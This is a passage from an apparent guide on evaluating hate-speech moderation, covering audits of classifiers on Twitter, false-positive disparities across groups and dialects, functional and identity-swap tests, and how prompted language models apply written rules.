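They then ran publicly available classifiers on the tweets and measured average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the prevalence of hate speech. The mean across models, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, the set of constructed test cases, 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

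Part of this drop occurs because average precision falls when hate is rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling hateful tweets from others. Precision falls from 98% to 17% in the news site's example for the same reason. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers became four times worse at recognising hate. But hate is rarer on a real platform, so the low figure is the relevant one for an operator deciding what to delete.

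The rest of the drop has to do with the kinds of text people post. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were from 2.5 times (in French) to 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. Classifiers confuse the two because both contain swearing and insults, and offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate to question it. In ten of the twelve samples, political hate was overrepresented among the hateful tweets they missed. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate, so the classifiers may again have failed because their training data had few examples. The best classifier did not reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples.

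These results are still uncertain despite the 240,000 labels, because few of the tweets were hateful. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, and even the Indian one had just 430. Perspective's average precision in English was 10.1%, give or take 3.5 points. The researchers tested only public models. Platforms' private models may do better because they can use users' histories and reports.

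### What Twitter left up

The 2026 audit enlarged the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues sampled 30,000 tweets at random and 15,000 in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. Their labellers applied Twitter's hateful conduct policy, which did not protect political groups, and the prevalence was 0.29%, lower than in HateDay. That still amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages.

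Five months later, the researchers found that about 80% of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples were still online. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of them. The other 11.8% had disappeared individually, and the researchers could not tell whether Twitter or the user had deleted them. Twitter's moderation as a whole, including its software, staff and reports from users, therefore had a recall of at most about 20% for hate under its own rules.

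Even that figure may overstate how much hate Twitter removed, because harmless tweets disappear too. After adjustment for language and some features of the tweets, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to be gone than others, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 5.6. In a comparison of several kinds of violation, scams were 29 points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Tweets that explicitly called for violence were not found to be more or less likely to be gone than other hateful tweets, but there were only 60 of them, so the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about 15 points.

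Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, during those five months. The researchers attribute the low removal rate mostly to the previous management, because its moderation team stayed for about a month after the takeover and the most evident violent hate also remained online through that month. Excluding authors whose suspended accounts Musk had restored did not change the results.

### No threshold worked

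Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold, in any language, at which a classifier caught most of the hate on Twitter without also flagging large numbers of permitted tweets. If Twitter had let a classifier delete tweets without human review, it would have either removed many permitted tweets or left up most of the hate. Perspective ranked tweets best in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.31 in French down to 0.02 in Turkish, which it does not officially support.

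They also gave each tweet to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, with a definition of hate speech and instructions to answer 1 or 0. It showed the same trade-off, catching much of the hate but with very low precision. They tried only one prompt, and newer models exist. But GPT-5.1 came out three years after the tweets, so the age of the classifiers cannot fully explain the poor results.

The scores were much more useful for deciding what to read first. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful. That is far too few to justify deleting the whole group, but a moderator who read it would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as one who read tweets at random.

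HateDay gives a formula for how much reading this takes. The share of all texts that moderators must review is

recall × prevalence / precision.

On the news site, 0.8 × 0.005 / 0.167 gives 2.4%, which matches the 2,390 flags a day. On Twitter, moderators would have had to read at least 10% of each day's tweets to find more than 80% of the hate. In English alone, that was 5.1 million tweets a day. If they had read only 1%, they would have found 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the languages and countries.

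### What human review would have cost

In the audit, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a Twitter where software ranks tweets and human moderators decide which to remove. The best classifier for each language scores every tweet, and the program multiplies the score by log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies and shares in the tweet's first ten minutes. This moves popular hateful tweets up the list, while the logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from crowding out the rest. Moderators read from the top down, each covering 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day. Three moderators read each tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day. The simulation assumes that moderators recognise all the hate they read and remove it before more people see it.

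The researchers took staff numbers from a report that the company filed in 2023 and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech. With that staff, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of people's exposure to hate across the six languages for which the report gave numbers. It would have prevented much more in English, French and German, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

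Preventing 80% of the exposure would have taken about 21,700 moderators across the eight languages. At 20 dollars an hour in the United States, and less where living costs are lower, their wages would come to 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of 5.08 billion dollars, or 2.6% with one reviewer per tweet instead of three. Moderating English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, while Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10%. Moderating German would cost about 21 million dollars, less than half the maximum fine of 50 million euros under German law at the time.

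Finding 80% of the hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, about twice as much as preventing 80% of the exposure. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% drew 80% of the reactions, so moderators can prevent most of the exposure by reading relatively few tweets. This approach works less well for harassment than for hate, because a threat can do harm even if only its target reads it.

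Some of the assumptions overstate the cost of review, since platforms often use a single reviewer. Others understate it, because the costs leave out managers, training and offices, and real moderators make mistakes. The three labellers in the study agreed only moderately on what was hateful, with a kappa of 0.50. The simulation also uses reactions in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure success. Those reactions had already happened when the tweets were ranked, so no moderator could have prevented them, and the result holds only if later attention goes to the same tweets.

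### Money or technology

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that "persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". They also conclude that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech. The two conclusions are compatible only because the first assumes that people make the final decision. The audit shows, in eight languages, that there is a technical limit on what a classifier can safely delete alone, but the simulation suggests that a rich company could pay people to work around it.

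Arabic and Turkish account for much of the total cost of human review for all eight languages. The classifiers were worst at ranking hate in these two languages, so moderators must read much more to find the same share of it. Better classifiers would make review cheaper, so the persistence of hate in those languages is partly a technical problem.

A small site has far less to check than Twitter did. One moderator could read all 2,390 of the news site's daily flags in under seven hours at ten seconds each. At the audit's slower pace, with three people reading every comment, the work would take nine moderators. The editors would have to decide how much checking to do, but lack of time would not be a reasonable excuse for letting the software delete 1,990 permitted comments a day without any check.

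## Testing whose legitimate speech is flagged

The classifier on the invented news site flags 2% of permitted comments, but the rate could be much higher for some readers. Suppose that 5,000 of the 99,500 permitted comments each day are in a minority dialect, and the classifier flags 6% of them. Those 300 comments are about 15% of the day's 1,990 wrong flags, though the group writes only 5% of the permitted comments. The rate for everybody else is 1.8%, so an editor who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

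People who write in the dialect would probably notice if the site deleted every flagged comment. If each of a person's comments ran the same risk, someone who posted one permitted comment a day in the dialect would have an 84% chance of losing at least one within a month, compared with about 42% for other users.

### Four kinds of speech that classifiers misread

Classifiers sometimes flag a harmless comment because it mentions a group. In slides on the website of Data Council, a conference organiser, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" has a toxicity score of 0.82. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces this kind of error to the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw used for training. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times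 as likely to be toxic as the average comment. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The model learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse, as the football classifier did with topic words.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without hostility, are harder to classify. For example, a reader might comment on an article about a charity race, "Proud queer runner, first marathon, wish me luck!" Whether such a word is hostile often depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a classifier that receives only the text may not have that information.

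*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested Perspective and eight language-model systems on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected communities labelled each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. The systems' agreement with the majority label was close to chance, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The systems did worst on the n-word. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. But the community's labels depend on the author belonging to the group, and a site's moderators seldom know whether that is true, so they can't always apply those labels either.

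Counter-speech challenges abuse, often by quoting it. Suppose one reader calls disabled people scroungers and another replies, "Calling disabled people scroungers is cruel." The site's rule allows the reply, but a classifier may flag it because it repeats the insult. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes such errors to a failure to distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and reports that teaching models the distinction reduces them. The paper also warns that people can use counter-speech to harass their political opponents, so exempting all quoted abuse would let some harassment through.

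Classifiers often flag dialect and slang because of a swear word used only for emphasis. Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, ran Perspective on tweets. A tweet in slang about perhaps having to work from home because of the coronavirus scored 0.84, and one praising somebody's style scored 0.88. A tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored only 0.47. Swearing was the strongest predictor of a high score. Features of African American English also went with higher scores, which fits the earlier evidence that labellers misjudge the dialect. Scores also differed significantly by age and race, though crowd workers guessed both from users' profiles.

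### Comparing false positive rates

The most direct test uses the random sample that moderators have already labelled. The editors take the permitted comments, pick out those that belong to a group, and calculate what share of them the classifier flagged. They then divide that by the share for all permitted comments. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, call the result speech suppression:

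speech suppression = group's false positive rate / overall false positive rate.

For the dialect on the news site, the ratio is 6% / 2% = 3. A ratio of 1 means that the classifier wrongly flags the group's comments at the average rate.

The ratio understates the gap for large groups, because the overall rate includes the group itself. If a group wrote half of all permitted comments, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of those and 1% of the rest, the ratio would be only 1.5, although the group's rate was three times everyone else's. The editors should also look at the rates themselves, since a ratio of 3 could mean 6% against 2% or 0.03% against 0.01%.

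Testers also have to decide whether a group's comments are those its members wrote or those that mention it. Few sites know their readers' backgrounds, so researchers usually sort texts by what they mention. Proebsting and colleagues did this for several datasets with lists of slurs, slang and neutral terms, mostly from Wikipedia. Compared with labels assigned by hand, the results were between 93% and 99.8% accurate. The highest figure, for texts about straight people, is less impressive than it looks because such texts made up only about 0.3% of the hand-labelled comments, so a program that never found any would have been 99.7% accurate. A list of identity words also cannot find comments in a dialect, so the site needs labellers who know the dialect to identify them.

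Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services on about 568,000 texts and nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people. Most of the texts were comments and short posts. About 24,000 were longer, mainly summaries of films and television episodes, which counted as acceptable if the age rating suited teenagers. The table gives the group with the highest ratio for each service:

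| Service | What the ratio compares | Comments and short posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | False positive rates | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | False positive rates | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Anthropic's Claude | False positive rates | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| OpenAI | Median scores | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| Google | Median scores | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
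| Perspective | Median scores | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

Perspective seems to do well here, but its figures compare scores instead of flags. A ratio of 1.58 means that the median score of acceptable texts about LGBT people was 58% higher than the median for all acceptable texts. If both medians were low, a site might delete hardly any texts from either group. OpenAI's service returns both flags and scores, and for the longer texts its worst ratio is 5.05 by flags but 1.88 by scores. A site that deletes comments above a threshold should therefore count flags at that threshold.

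Overall, the services were more likely to wrongly flag texts about seven of the nine groups, all but straight people and Christians, than other texts, though results varied somewhat by service. The seven included men and white people as well as minorities. Services tended to mislabel texts about disability as self-harm, texts about LGBT and straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A site that used only a service's scores for threats and insults might avoid some of these errors.

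A news site should also test whether the classifier wrongly flags political comments. For each service, the researchers read 50 short texts that it had wrongly flagged, and found that 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of Claude's involved politics. They do not say how much of the acceptable text was political, so the error rate for political speech is unknown.

### Swapping identity words

A high ratio does not show that the identity word caused the flags, because summaries of films about men may contain more violence. To isolate the word's effect, the editors can write a harmless sentence with a blank, fill the blank with one identity word after another, and compare the scores. Only that word changes, so any difference in the scores must come from it.

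Jiang and Vosoughi list scores that Perspective gave in August 2017, six months after its release:

| Sentence beginning "I am a ..." | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| man | 0.20 |
| woman | 0.42 |
| gay man | 0.57 |
| white man | 0.66 |
| black man | 0.80 |
| gay black man | 0.82 |
| black woman | 0.85 |

A site that deleted everything above 0.8 would have published the first sentence and removed the last. A word's effect on the score also depended on the rest of the sentence. Adding "gay" raised the score of "I am a man" by 0.37 but that of "I am a black man" by only 0.02, so editors should test combinations as well as single words.

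In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues used this method to test five commercial services on about 35,000 pairs of sentences, some from templates and others from real posts. In each pair, one sentence named a dominant group and the other a minority. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Words for Latin Americans usually scored lower than "white".

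Swapping one identity term for another works as a test only if the sentence still means much the same. "I am proud to be gay" and "I am proud to be straight" have different associations, so a moderator might reasonably react to them differently. Changing one word also cannot test how a classifier treats a dialect, but speakers could write the same message in the dialect and in standard English.

Swap test results can also conflict with results for real texts. Hartmann and colleagues expected Google's service to score sentences about Muslims much higher, because it had wrongly flagged so many harmless texts about them. The swaps showed no large effect, so an editor who had used only that test would have missed the problem. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the flags.

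### Testing one ability at a time

Software engineers use functional tests to check whether a program can do one particular thing. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has 29 such tests for hate speech classifiers, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants" as a contrast. A classifier that reacts mainly to "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

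The researchers chose what to test by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate. One interviewee said that in counter-speech "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and that the system would pick that up. The researchers then wrote 3,901 short texts, most of them from templates, and had five people label each one. If fewer than four of the five agreed with a text's intended label, the researchers dropped it along with others from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

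Perspective and SiftNinja, another commercial service, got these shares of some of the tests right in the winter of 2020–21:

| Kind of text | Hateful? | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | No | 84% | 100% |
| Praise for a group | No | 54% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 28% | 19% |
| Quotation of hate to denounce it | No | 16% | 80% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | No | 4% | 96% |
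| Dehumanising statement | Yes | 99% | 10% |
| Insult to a group without open abuse | Yes | 85% | 0% |

SiftNinja passed most of the tests on harmless texts because it flagged very little. As the last two rows show, it caught only 9% of all the hateful texts. Yet it still flagged four-fifths of the reclaimed slurs.

Perspective wrongly flagged more than 80% of the counter-speech, whichever group the speaker was defending. Comparing results by group would not have revealed this weakness, because on sentences that differed only in the group they named, Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups in the test. By contrast, a model the researchers trained on a Twitter dataset was 35% accurate on sentences about women and about 70% accurate for every other group. The editors need to compare results both by group and by type of speech, because either comparison alone can miss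 a weakness.

Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness. Their test texts are all in English, average nine words, and come without any surrounding conversation. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A model can also score very high on HateCheck and do far worse on real comments, as GPT-6 Sol did.

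The news site can write its own functional tests from its harassment rule. To test the clause that lets readers quote abuse to answer it, the editors might pair "You're a parasite, Helen" with "Stop calling Helen a parasite." Thirty pairs for each exception would take an afternoon to write. Comments that the site has wrongly removed are also good test cases. The editors can't use these tests to estimate how many comments the site would wrongly remove, because the tests don't reflect how often readers write each kind of comment.

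### Five commercial services on four datasets

The swap test was one part of the audit in *Lost in Moderation*, for which Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries in 2024. They also measured error rates on four labelled datasets. Civil Comments consists of longer comments, HateXplain of short and often explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) of posts with implied stereotypes. ToxiGen is partly machine-written and contains hate without open abuse. These are the shares of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged:

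| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

The rate of wrongful flags depends about as much on the dataset as on the service. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of one dataset and 42.3% of another. Its low rate on Civil Comments may be partly because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the researchers kept only texts on which all the labellers agreed, so the test left out the borderline comments that a real site receives.

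Half of the texts in each dataset were hateful, so precision would be much lower on a real site, where hateful texts are rarer. About 96% of Perspective's flags on Civil Comments were correct, but at the same error rates only about 11% would be correct on the news site.

Harmless texts about some groups were flagged much more often than average. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. A newspaper that deleted every comment this service flagged could lose most of its readers' discussion of Jewish life.

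The same services also missed much of the hate expressed without obviously hateful words. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 52%. The researchers examined these errors with SHAP, which hides words in a text to calculate how much each one contributes to the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often pushed harmless texts over the threshold, while words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts. Reliance on individual words therefore helps explain both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold to catch more implicit hate would also flag more harmless mentions of the same groups.

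The researchers also sorted a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts by type. Depending on the service, counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them and reclaimed slurs 0% to 10%. These small shares are consistent with the poor results on HateCheck. If only a few comments in a hundred are counter-speech, a classifier can flag most of them and still make most of its mistakes on other kinds of speech. An editor who ranked problems by the number of wrong flags could therefore overlook a kind of speech the software almost always removes.

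### Whether a repair carries over to new speech

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the problem with "gay" by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, to the 127,820 comments in the training data. They used enough passages containing the affected identity words that toxic texts were no more common among texts with those words than in the data as a whole. They also matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tended to be short.

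To measure the effect, they filled templates with about 50 identity words and compared the false positive rate for each word with the overall rate:

total gap = Σ |overall rate − rate for the word|.

The total gap fell by 29%. Adding 4,620 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia articles instead raised it by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of texts, not from the extra data. The model remained about as good at separating toxic comments from others. But more than two-thirds of the gap remained, and the test sentences were artificial. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by members of the same team, uses real comments that people had labelled for mentions of identity. It also proposes measures that need no threshold, because the choice of threshold can drastically change the result.

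Jigsaw's work evidently reduced the error it targeted, but later audits found that Perspective still misclassified other kinds of speech. Jiang and Vosoughi saw clear improvement by 2020 on sentences like "I am a gay man", but harmless swearing and slang still received high scores. In the 2024 audit, neutral mentions of a group made up only 6% of Perspective's wrong flags in the sample, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services, but Perspective still had trouble with slurs and counter-speech.

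OpenAI's moderation service allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI used template sentences to train it. When Proebsting and colleagues ran it on Dixon and colleagues' templates, the speech suppression ratio was at or near zero for seven of the nine groups, but 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. Texts about non-Christian religions had a ratio of 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 on the whole collection of comments and short posts, the highest of any group. An editor who tested the service only with templates would conclude that it was unusually lenient towards comments about those religions.

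*HateBench* (2025) found that hate speech detectors can perform differently on human-written and machine-written texts about the same group. The news site's readers may increasingly use language models to write or polish their comments, so testing the classifier on old, human-written comments may not predict how it performs on new ones.

A vendor that says it has fixed a classifier should have to show results on texts it did not use to develop the fix. The site can help by keeping its own test sentences private and writing new ones after each update. It should also recalculate the group rates on recent comments, since a classifier can pass every prepared test and still misclassify what the site's readers are writing now.

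### When a group is too small to measure

In a random sample of 20,000 comments, the news site would find about 1,000 permitted comments in the minority dialect. If the classifier flagged 60 of them, the 95% interval for the group's false positive rate would run from 4.7% to 7.6%, and even the low end would be more than twice the average.

If another group writes only 200 comments a day, the same sample would contain about 40 of them. If the classifier wrongly flagged two, the interval would run from 1.4% to 16.5%, so the group's rate of wrong flags could be slightly below average or eight times the average. Even if it wrongly flagged none, the interval would still reach 8.8%, so the sample could not rule out a rate well above average.

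The editors can get a better estimate without labelling a much larger random sample. They can run the classifier on all the comments they can identify as the group's over three months, about 18,000, and have moderators read only the flagged ones. If the classifier flags 1,100 and the moderators find that the rules allow 1,020 of those, the false positive rate is about 1,020 / 18,000, or 5.7%. The exact denominator is the number of permitted comments, but so few comments break the rules that the total is close enough. Reading the 1,100 would take about three hours. Finding the group's comments is the difficult part. The editors could use a list of words or a panel of readers who agree to take part, but either method will miss some people, who may write differently from those it finds.

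Researchers often combine small groups instead. Proebsting and colleagues, for example, put all non-Christian religions in one group and all non-white people in another. This gives narrower intervals but can hide the problem the test was meant to find. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of 900 comments about one religion and 12% of 100 about another, the combined rate is only 3%. The editors should at least look at the separate counts before they rely on the combined figure.

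Testing many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. If nine groups each have a separate 95% confidence interval and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 37%. A surprising result for one small group is a reason to collect more of its comments before changing the classifier.

Some groups will remain too small for any of these methods. Hartmann and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion about disabled people from their swap test, because one set of sentences did not include them and the other had very few examples. For such a group, the news site can ask members to write test sentences and read the comments the classifier flags. They may find a recurring mistake the editors would not have thought to look for, even if nobody can yet say how often it happens.

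## Testing a language model that applies written rules

Many of the errors described so far occur because developers train a classifier on one idea of abuse and a site uses it to enforce another. A general-purpose language model can avoid this mismatch by working from the site's own rule. On the invented news site, the prompt would contain the harassment rule, the article's headline, the thread so far and the new comment. It would end with an instruction to answer "allowed" or "forbidden" and to name the clause that applies.

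The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks another, so the same comment can get a different verdict on a second run. Some moderation programs use the probabilities of the permitted answers instead of a written answer, which gives the site a score to compare with a threshold.

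### What prompting solves

The site needs no training set of its own, and readers, moderators and software can all work from the same rule. If the editors decide before an election that readers may insult candidates as well as serving politicians, they can change a sentence in the rule and test the new version the same day. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes OpenAI's early claim that GPT-4 could "adapt instantly to policy updates".

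The prompt can also include context that a single comment lacks. If it contains the reader's last forty comments to Helen and her request that he stop, the model has the evidence needed to apply the pursuit clause.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, adds in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that language models could protect against wrongful removals, give users better explanations and spare human reviewers some distressing material.

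The cost is no longer prohibitive. At the prices Paschalides and colleagues recorded for short test sentences, checking the news site's 100,000 daily comments would cost about $12 a day with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $118 with GPT-6 Sol. Including a long rule and a whole thread in every prompt would cost more.

Prompted models also perform fairly well compared with trained ones on unfamiliar data, which an off-the-shelf classifier faces on every new site. Edman and colleagues gave their 17 tasks to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, without training it on them, and it averaged 0.553. Their own Qwen3 model, which had a large training set, averaged 0.564 on datasets left out of its training.

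So prompting can remove the mismatch between the site's rule and the definition someone else used to train a model. The site still needs to test whether the model applies the rule in its prompt.

### The model's own idea of abuse

Language models differ in what they treat as hate or harassment even before anyone gives them a rule. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured these differences with about 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each of the 958,500 hateful sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of more than fifty hateful phrases, and most ended with a call to exclude or harm the group. The rest were positive or neutral controls.

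They ran seven systems: the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 24.11 and DeepSeek V3, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective. All four language models now have successors. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of hate speech, because they wanted to see how each model would apply the term by default. These are the average scores that six of the systems gave to identical hateful sentences about two of the groups:

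| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Some of the scores measure confidence that a text is hateful, while Perspective's measures toxicity, so a gap between two systems' scores doesn't translate directly into a gap in removals. Comparisons within one system are safer. OpenAI's service scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as those about "woke people", while Mistral's scored both near the maximum. Neither result is wrong in itself, since some platforms protect political groups and others don't. But an editor who replaced one service with the other would change which insults the site treats as hate, even if its written rules stayed the same.

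Across all 125 groups, the systems' scores varied least for sexual orientation, gender and race, and most for education and for interests such as animal rights activism. This is a problem for a news site, where many arguments are about these last two subjects.

Two models given the same definition can have very different error rates. Paschalides and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol the same definition and tested them on 1,924 posts from Twitter and Gab. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. The number of posts in each class implies that Luna wrongly flagged about 44% of the posts that were not hateful, and Sol about 20%. Both models are from OpenAI, which has since released newer ones that may differ again.

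### Does the rule change the right verdicts?

The obvious test is to run a model with and without the rule and compare the results. Paschalides and colleagues did this with seven models on four datasets, adding each dataset's definition to the prompt. Six of the models were set up as "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The seventh, CoPE, is a small language model whose developers trained it to apply whatever policy it receives.

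Macro-F1 rose significantly in eight of the 28 comparisons, fell significantly in eight, and did not change significantly in the other twelve. CoPE's agreement with the labels fell on three of the four datasets. The researchers did not test the strongest models, Luna and Sol, without a definition, so the experiment does not show how much those models depend on one.

The averages also hide many changes in individual verdicts. For the six decision models, the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of verdicts. One of them, built on Qwen3.5-4B, changed its verdict on 21% of the texts in one dataset, correcting the verdict on 7% of the texts and making it wrong on 14%. A smaller version changed almost a fifth of its verdicts while its macro-F1 moved by less than a point. An editor who checked only the overall score would have concluded that the definition made no difference, even though it would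 have changed the decisions on hundreds of people's comments.

Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, found something similar with the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism, which many governments and institutions have adopted. They tested eight freely downloadable models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of which people applying the definition had labelled antisemitic. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, plus QwQ 32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Developers have released stronger open models since.

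With the temperature at zero, adding the IHRA definition to the prompt left most models' F1 unchanged or slightly lower, but adding the definition together with its official examples helped most of them. The researchers then wrote a longer, five-step prompt and tested it with one step removed at a time. Checks for sarcasm and criticism helped, as did asking whether the post's author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. But most models seem to have done slightly better without the step that told them to compare the post with the definition.

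This doesn't prove that the models ignored the rule. Labellers sometimes misapply a definition, so a model can disagree with the labels while following the definition, or agree with them by chance while applying its own idea of abuse. But some of the mistakes are hard to attribute to the labellers. Models flagged posts merely for containing an offensive term, mislabelled quotations and news reports, and flagged the name Kiké because it resembles a slur.

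To tell whether a model follows the rule or merely agrees with the labels, Paschalides and colleagues recommend evaluating the same texts under several definitions. The news site's editors can easily do this by collecting 200 comments that insult politicians and running them through the model twice, once with the real rule, which allows such insults, and once with a version that forbids them. A model that follows the rule would flag none of the comments the first time and all 200 the second. If it flags 60 and then 190, the rule has an effect, but in 60 cases it didn't override the model's existing tendency to flag insults as abuse. To check whether changing one clause disturbs the others, the editors can also run both versions on 200 comments that insult fellow readers, which both forbid.

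### Small changes to the prompt

Two editors who word the same rule differently could get different removals. In the antisemitism study, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.57 when the prompt contained the definition and examples, and 0.66 when it also contained the five steps. Even 0.66 is too low for automatic deletion. If precision and recall were both 0.66, the model would wrongly flag about 7% of the harmless tweets. On the news site, where far fewer comments break the rule, the same error rate would produce some 7,000 wrong flags a day.

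More elaborate prompts are not reliably better. Paschalides and colleagues split each definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed formula. On three datasets, this raised macro-F1 significantly in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Neither Luna nor Sol improved significantly, and Luna lost 6.4 points on one dataset.

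Context that helps a human labeller can mislead a model. Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew its dialect. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, gave language models a similar hint, and the models assigned such tweets to hateful or abusive categories more often. An editor who added a sentence about dialect to the prompt to protect these speakers could therefore cause the model to flag more of their tweets.

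The prompt also affects how often the site gets no usable verdict. Some models in the antisemitism study refused to classify a post, ran past the length limit or answered "potentially". Gemma 3 12B failed in one of these ways on about 15% of posts, and Llama 3.1 8B on about 4%. The five-step prompt cut Llama's refusals to almost nothing. A test that leaves these posts out, as some of the study's comparisons did, can make a model look more useful than it would be on a site that has to decide what to do with every comment.

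### Repeated runs

Suppose that a model calls a particular comment forbidden in a share *p* of its runs. The chance that two runs disagree about the comment is

2 × p × (1 − p).

If a model has a 99% chance of removing a particular comment each time it is run, two runs will disagree about 2% of the time. If the chance is 60%, they will disagree 48% of the time, and whether the comment stays up will depend mostly on chance. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 language models on hate speech in Bangla and found substantial instability in their judgements.

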